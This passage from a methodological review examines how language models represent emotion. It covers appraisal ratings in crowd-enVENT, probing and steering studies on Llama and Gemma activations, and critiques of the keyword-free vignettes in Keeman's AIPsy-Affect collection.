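| Fear | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Guilt | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Sadness | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

All four kinds of event were very unpleasant, but the writers blamed themselves for the events that made them feel guilty and other people for the events that made them angry. Anger and fear are neighbours on the circumplex, yet their causes differ clearly. Fear and sadness look almost the same in this table, so other appraisals have to separate them. One is how urgently the event needed a response, which averaged 3.9 for fear and 3.3 for sadness.

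Appraisal ratings record how someone judged an event but not what happened, so they capture only part of what a description conveys. A small neural network given the writers' 21 ratings but not their texts chose among 13 labels (12 emotions and "no emotion") with a macro F1 of .35, compared with .08 for guessing. The language model RoBERTa, trained on the texts alone, reached .59. Adding the ratings raised this only to .61, although the gain for guilt was larger (.48 to .58).

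### Hiding the emotion word

Many of the descriptions name the emotion because writers had to complete a sentence that contained it. Troiano and colleagues masked 1,200 of them by replacing the emotion's name, its other forms and its synonyms with three dots. Five people then read each masked text and chose the emotion they thought the writer had felt.

The readers' majority choices had a macro F1 of .56, so even people often can't identify the writer's emotion when the text doesn't name it. One writer felt pride at organising an aunt's funeral, but all five readers chose sadness. A program that relied on the word *funeral* would have made the same mistake.

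Masking also leaves the topic in place. *Spider* and *night* are among the most frequent nouns in the fear descriptions, as are *degree* and *award* in the pride descriptions. Early in the project, so many people wrote about death and illness for sadness that the researchers listed the overused topics for each emotion and asked later writers to avoid them. This weakened the link between topic and emotion but could not remove it.

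### Appraisals in a model's activations

*Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) suggested that nearly all emotion classifiers of the time had learned word associations rather than how to interpret events. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked inside newer models for signs that they interpret events. They asked ten instruction-tuned models to name the emotion in crowd-enVENT descriptions and analysed only those where the model's answer matched the writer's, at least 2,700 per model. Like Choi and Weber's filter, this one probably favours texts whose wording makes the emotion obvious.

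In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, probes for emotion stopped improving at about layer 10. From layer 9 onward, the last token also drew heavily on emotionally important words earlier in the text. Keeman points out that a model simply picking up emotion keywords would show the same pattern.

Tak and colleagues then trained a probe for each appraisal a, which predicts a text's rating from its activation x:

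predicted rating = v_a · x + b_a.

The researchers compared the direction v_a with w_e, the direction of the probe for emotion e. The similarities made psychological sense at every layer. For example, anger was close to the appraisal that someone else was responsible. The similarities were strongest in the early layers and almost vanished by the last one. The researchers conclude that appraisals provide a foundation for the model's representation of emotions.

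The early layers are an odd place for this foundation, because the appraisal probes could barely predict the ratings there. The similarity may come from the labels instead. If the activations were pure noise, each probe's direction would roughly be a sum of the activations weighted by the values it was trained to predict, so that

cos(v_a, w_e) ≈ corr(r_a, y_e),

where r_a holds the ratings for all texts, and y_e is 1 for texts labelled e and 0 for the rest. Angry writers did blame other people, so the two directions would be similar even if the model had learned nothing. Shuffling the activations among the texts while keeping the labels in place would show how much of the pattern arises this way.

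The steering results are stronger evidence. For each appraisal, the researchers removed the part of its direction that the other appraisals could explain and added the rest to the activations at layer 9. Increasing other people's responsibility made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it produced more "guilt". Increasing pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride". Appraisal theory predicts all of these changes. The method gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

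A direction with these effects could still represent vocabulary. Descriptions of events caused by other people are likely to mention colleagues, partners and what they did, while descriptions of guilt are about what "I" did, so the probe may have learned the typical language of blame. Tak and colleagues also accept that appraisals may only correlate with emotions in the model rather than cause them, and they ran the steering experiments on this one small model.

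### Ninety-six scenes without emotion words

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 new vignettes instead of masking existing texts. The vignettes contain no emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. In one, a table is laid for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photograph and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. The vignettes cover rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance, with four vignettes in each of three domains per emotion. There are also 96 neutral texts from the same domains.

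For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts containing emotion words, ten for each emotion, from crowd-enVENT. That collection has no label for vigilance or anticipation, so the ten texts used for vigilance must have had some other label.

The six models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt began with two worked examples and ended with "Answer:", and Keeman measured the activation at the colon. The examples contained emotion words, but leaving them out made almost no difference in the one model where Keeman checked. The table gives the best AUC for each task.

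| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B tuned | 1.000 | .999 | .933 |
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | .954 |
| Llama 8B tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | .981 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | .988 |
| Gemma 9B tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | .987 |
| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | .989 |

The probes still detected that a scene was emotional when emotion words were removed, but their AUC for identifying the emotion fell by 1.1 to 6.6%. Keeman concludes that the models have two mechanisms, one that detects emotional significance and one that categorizes the emotion, and that only the second depends on keywords.

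The results rule out the simplest keyword account. They also suggest that the probes detect more than valence, since a probe that detected only valence would reach an AUC of about .79 when four of the eight emotions are clearly unpleasant. Keeman gives the chance level as 12.5%, but that is for accuracy. Chance for an AUC is .5, so the margin over chance is smaller than it appears.

The way Keeman tested the probes may also have made the task easier. Keeman split the data into five parts at random, balancing the emotions across them but apparently not the domains. For a given test vignette, the training texts would then usually include others about the same emotion *and* domain. If the scenes of grief over a death share words like *urn* and *photograph*, the probe could recognise the kind of scene instead of the emotion. Training on two domains and testing on the third would prevent this.

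### Vocabulary or situation

The probes detected emotional scenes early, with AUC reaching its ceiling after 9 to 38% of the layers (layer 3 of 32 in the tuned Llama 8B). The colon is the same in every prompt, so any information there about the vignette must have come from earlier tokens within a few layers. That information may be little more than a weighted average of the vignette's words, which is close to what Barenholtz's static baseline computes. In Claude, however, the difference between a safe and a dangerous dose of Tylenol emerged only in later layers. Early detection therefore fits the explanation that the probes respond to vocabulary at least as well as the explanation that the model understands the situation.

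Another experiment also suggests that the models use context. Keeman disabled attention layers, which pass information between tokens, one at a time and counted a layer as critical if accuracy fell by more than 20% without it. In the tuned Llama 1B, only one of the 16 layers was critical for texts with emotion words, but 12 were critical for the vignettes. Identifying an emotion without keywords may therefore require the model to combine more information from across the text. Alternatively, the model may have been less sure of its answers for the vignettes, making them easier to disrupt. In the 8B and 9B models, losing a single attention layer rarely mattered for either kind of text.

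Probes also transferred between the two sets of texts. Those trained on texts with emotion words identified the emotions of the vignettes with an AUC of .81 to .94, and those trained on the vignettes reached .92 to .96 on the texts with emotion words. The sets differ in author and format, so the probes must have learned something that both contain. Part of it could be vocabulary, since Barenholtz's static vectors for emotion names also worked on stories that left those names out.

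Keeman's main causal evidence for two mechanisms is harder to interpret. Keeman copied activations from a text with emotion words into the model as it processed a vignette about a *different* emotion. All 17 attempts succeeded, which Keeman takes as a sign that the activations carried a general signal of emotional importance and not a specific emotion. However, the paper defines success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, activations from a text about rage shifted the model's answer about a grief scene towards rage, so the specific emotion carried over. The experiment supports two mechanisms only if Keeman counted success in some other way.

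### A matched neutral for every vignette

In April 2026, Keeman released AIPsy-Affect, a larger collection for other researchers to use. It has 192 vignettes covering the same eight emotions in six domains, including financial betrayal, medical or institutional failure, and inheritance. Each vignette has a matched neutral text in which nothing emotional is at stake. The collection also has 48 less intense vignettes and 48 texts that are vivid but unemotional, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass.

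In one vignette, a father has flung papers across the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals, each just under the reporting limit. The brother had recently sat at the table with him and advised him to save more for the girl. The father picks up the phone, puts it down, and picks it up again. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4%, the six transactions are automatic deposits, and the brother is a co-signatory who came to dinner. The father checks his phone and goes back to his spreadsheet. The two versions have 82 and 81 words.

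Keeman checked the texts with three existing tools. VADER scores sentiment using a list of positive and negative words and some simple rules. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links about 14,000 words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The third is a small language model trained to classify emotions, and it takes each word's context into account.

For each tool, Keeman reports a Mann–Whitney U statistic, the number of vignette–neutral pairs in which the vignette scores higher. Dividing U by the total number of pairs, 192 × 192 = 36,864, gives the AUC. The paper labels two of the resulting values, .312 and .733, as rank-biserial correlations, but they are AUCs. VADER's value, .312, is below .5 because it scores the vignettes as less positive than the neutral texts, so its AUC for separating the two sets is 1 − .312 = .688.

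| Tool | What it scores | AUC, vignettes against neutrals |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | Overall sentiment of the words | .69 |
| NRC Emotion Lexicon | Share of negative words | .61 |
| Contextual classifier | Probability that the text is emotional | .73 |

The contextual classifier was therefore only slightly better than a word list at telling the emotional scenes from their neutral versions. VADER separated the vignettes from the neutral versions better than it separated the texts with emotion words from the same neutral versions (.63), partly because half of those texts express mostly pleasant emotions, which raises their scores.

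The 441 strongly positive or negative words that VADER found were words about events, such as *wrong* and *approved*, and none was an emotion label. The difference in the NRC result is small, about four extra negative words per thousand, or one for every three vignettes.

Neither list identified a vignette's emotion. VADER gave scenes of amazement and admiration negative scores on average, and scenes of rage and grief slightly positive ones. Only two of the eight NRC categories varied significantly between emotions, and only weakly (p = .025 and .042, before correcting for eight tests). But these lists assign each word a fixed meaning, while a probe trained on the vignettes can learn any regular difference in wording, even one that contradicts the words' usual sentiment.

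### Why the classifier scored below chance

The contextual classifier named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of the texts with emotion words. Keeman gives chance as 14.3%, or one in seven, because the classifier has seven labels (Ekman's six emotions plus *neutral*). None of these is a good match for admiration or vigilance, and such mismatches may well explain why a tool able to detect emotion did worse than guessing.

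Even if every vignette about those two emotions counted as wrong, random guessing would be right 10.7% of the time, about twice the actual score. Under that scoring, the highest possible score would be 75%, but the classifier reached 82.5% on the other texts, which cover the same eight emotions. Some label for at least one of the two must therefore have counted as correct, so the mismatch can explain only part of the low score.

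The classifier's tendency to answer *neutral* or *disgust* explains more of its 5.2% score. It gave the vignettes an average probability of only .44 of being emotional, so it must often have chosen *neutral*, which was never the right answer. Keeman found that much of the remaining probability went to *disgust*, whatever the emotion. Always answering *disgust* would score 12.5%, because one vignette in eight is about loathing, so a mixture of *disgust* and *neutral* answers could easily score 5.2%.

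The low score is also weak evidence about how much information the vignettes' words contain, because the classifier was trained on other kinds of text, whereas the probes in *Whether, Not Which* were trained on the vignettes themselves. Training a word-count classifier on vignettes from some domains and testing it on vignettes from the others would be a fairer comparison.

### What a matched pair guarantees

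Keeman states that if something in a model separates a vignette from its matched neutral, it cannot be relying on emotion keywords. That claim is fair, given how the texts were made and checked. The paper also makes the stronger claim that if the two sets differ systematically only in emotion, whatever separates them must be tracking emotion and not surface features. The VADER result shows that the texts do not meet this condition.

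The college-fund pair shows why, because the rewriting replaced *thrown* with *sorted*, *withdrawal* with *deposits*, and the reporting threshold with *automatic*. Dozens of words differ between the two versions, whereas the Tylenol messages differ in just one number, which would barely affect an average of static vectors. The neutral versions may also share a vocabulary, because each must turn a crisis into something routine, so a probe could learn to recognise spreadsheets and scheduled payments instead of distress.

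In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman ran the emotion detector on 24 vivid neutral texts. It gave them an average probability of .04 of being emotional, compared with .999 for the vignettes, so it was not responding to detailed writing. It was probably not just computing sentiment either, because VADER separates the 48 vivid texts in AIPsy-Affect from the matched neutrals almost as well as it separates the vignettes (.68 against .69). However, the texts about lathes and textile machinery use very different words from the vignettes about family betrayals, so a detector that had learned the vocabulary of human crises would also give them low scores.

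The natural way to test how much the vocabulary contributes would be to average static word vectors. No published study appears to have tried this on these pairs, although the texts and vectors are both freely available. An AUC near 1 would mean that emotion in these scenes can be detected without processing context. An AUC near VADER's .69 would mean that such simple methods leave most of the models' performance unexplained.

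A stricter kind of pair would keep every word and change only who did what:

- Tom emptied Sam's account. Sam lay awake all night.
- Sam emptied Tom's account. Sam lay awake all night.

Sam has reason to be angry in the first version and guilty in the second. The two have the same average word vector if the possessive ending counts as a separate token, as in GloVe, so no method that ignores word order could tell them apart. They differ in an appraisal, whether Sam or someone else was responsible. Pairs like this would be harder to write for grief or amazement, which depend less on who acted.

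Keeman also identifies weaknesses in particular categories. Some loathing vignettes use dehumanising language that a model may associate with disgust, such as calling a child a scheduling problem. Scenes of admiration and amazement may be more interesting than their neutral versions. One person wrote all the vignettes, and no independent panel of readers has confirmed that each conveys its intended emotion. The masked crowd-enVENT texts suggest that readers would often disagree.

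### From detecting emotion to a circumplex

As with Barenholtz's stories, a model could classify the emotions in these vignettes correctly without arranging them in a circumplex. A single direction shared by all eight emotions would be enough to detect that emotion is present.

The tests of arrangement in *Whether, Not Which* concern clusters. For each emotion and model, Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion from different domains had more similar activations than vignettes about different emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction. For most emotions, the difference in cosine similarity was .001 to .005, and the tests had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting effects that small. Simulations suggested that an 80% chance required a difference of .009. The null results therefore do not show that the clusters are absent.

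The differences look tiny partly because all the activations had so much in common. Unlike the emotion vectors in the story studies, these comparisons appear to use activations without subtracting a mean. If a shared component makes up 95% of each activation's squared length, then

cosine = .95 + .05ρ,

where ρ is the cosine similarity of what remains. A difference of .005 would then correspond to a difference of .10 in ρ. Subtracting the mean would make the effect easier to see, but it would magnify the noise too, so the tests would not gain much power.

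The strongest results were for grief, with uncorrected p-values of .004 in base Gemma 9B and .006 in tuned Llama 8B. Keeman calls these a directional signal. If the 48 tests were independent and no effects were real, at least two p-values would fall below .01 about 8% of the time, so even these results are weak evidence.

In four of the six models, the activations clustered more by which set of texts they came from than by emotion. The vignettes are in the third person and most of the crowd-enVENT descriptions are in the first, so this split may come from something other than emotion words. Instruction tuning strengthened the clustering by emotion in Llama 8B but weakened it in Gemma 9B.

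AIPsy-Affect only partly solves the problem of low statistical power. It doubles the number of vignettes per emotion to 24, but still has only four for each combination of emotion and domain, fewer than the 12 or so that Keeman had estimated were needed.

No published study appears to have derived valence and arousal axes from keyword-free vignettes, but AIPsy-Affect makes this possible. A researcher could subtract each matched neutral's activation from its vignette's, average the differences for each emotion, and compute the principal components of those averages. Because every emotion appears in the same six domains, the domains' average effects would cancel. Repeating the analysis with static word vectors would show how much of the result comes from vocabulary.

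Such a test could reveal a valence axis, but an arousal axis would be hard to detect. With only eight emotions, a correlation with human ratings must exceed .71 to be significant. Most of the eight are also high in arousal, and none resembles *calm* or *sleepy*, so the low-arousal half of the circle would be nearly empty. The less intense vignettes don't fill this gap, because a milder version of rage is irritation rather than serenity. Keeman warns against applying results from these texts to models of emotion based on valence and arousal.

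The masked crowd-enVENT texts cover more emotions, including boredom and relief, and come with ratings of each event. Troiano and colleagues suggest that valence is roughly pleasantness minus unpleasantness, and that arousal is roughly how much attention the event demanded minus how far the writer tried to shut it out. But these two measures correlate at about .93 across the average ratings for the 12 emotions. People try to shut out unpleasant events, so the proposed arousal score largely repeats valence and ranks relief as more arousing than anger. A researcher looking for a circumplex in these texts would first need separate arousal ratings.
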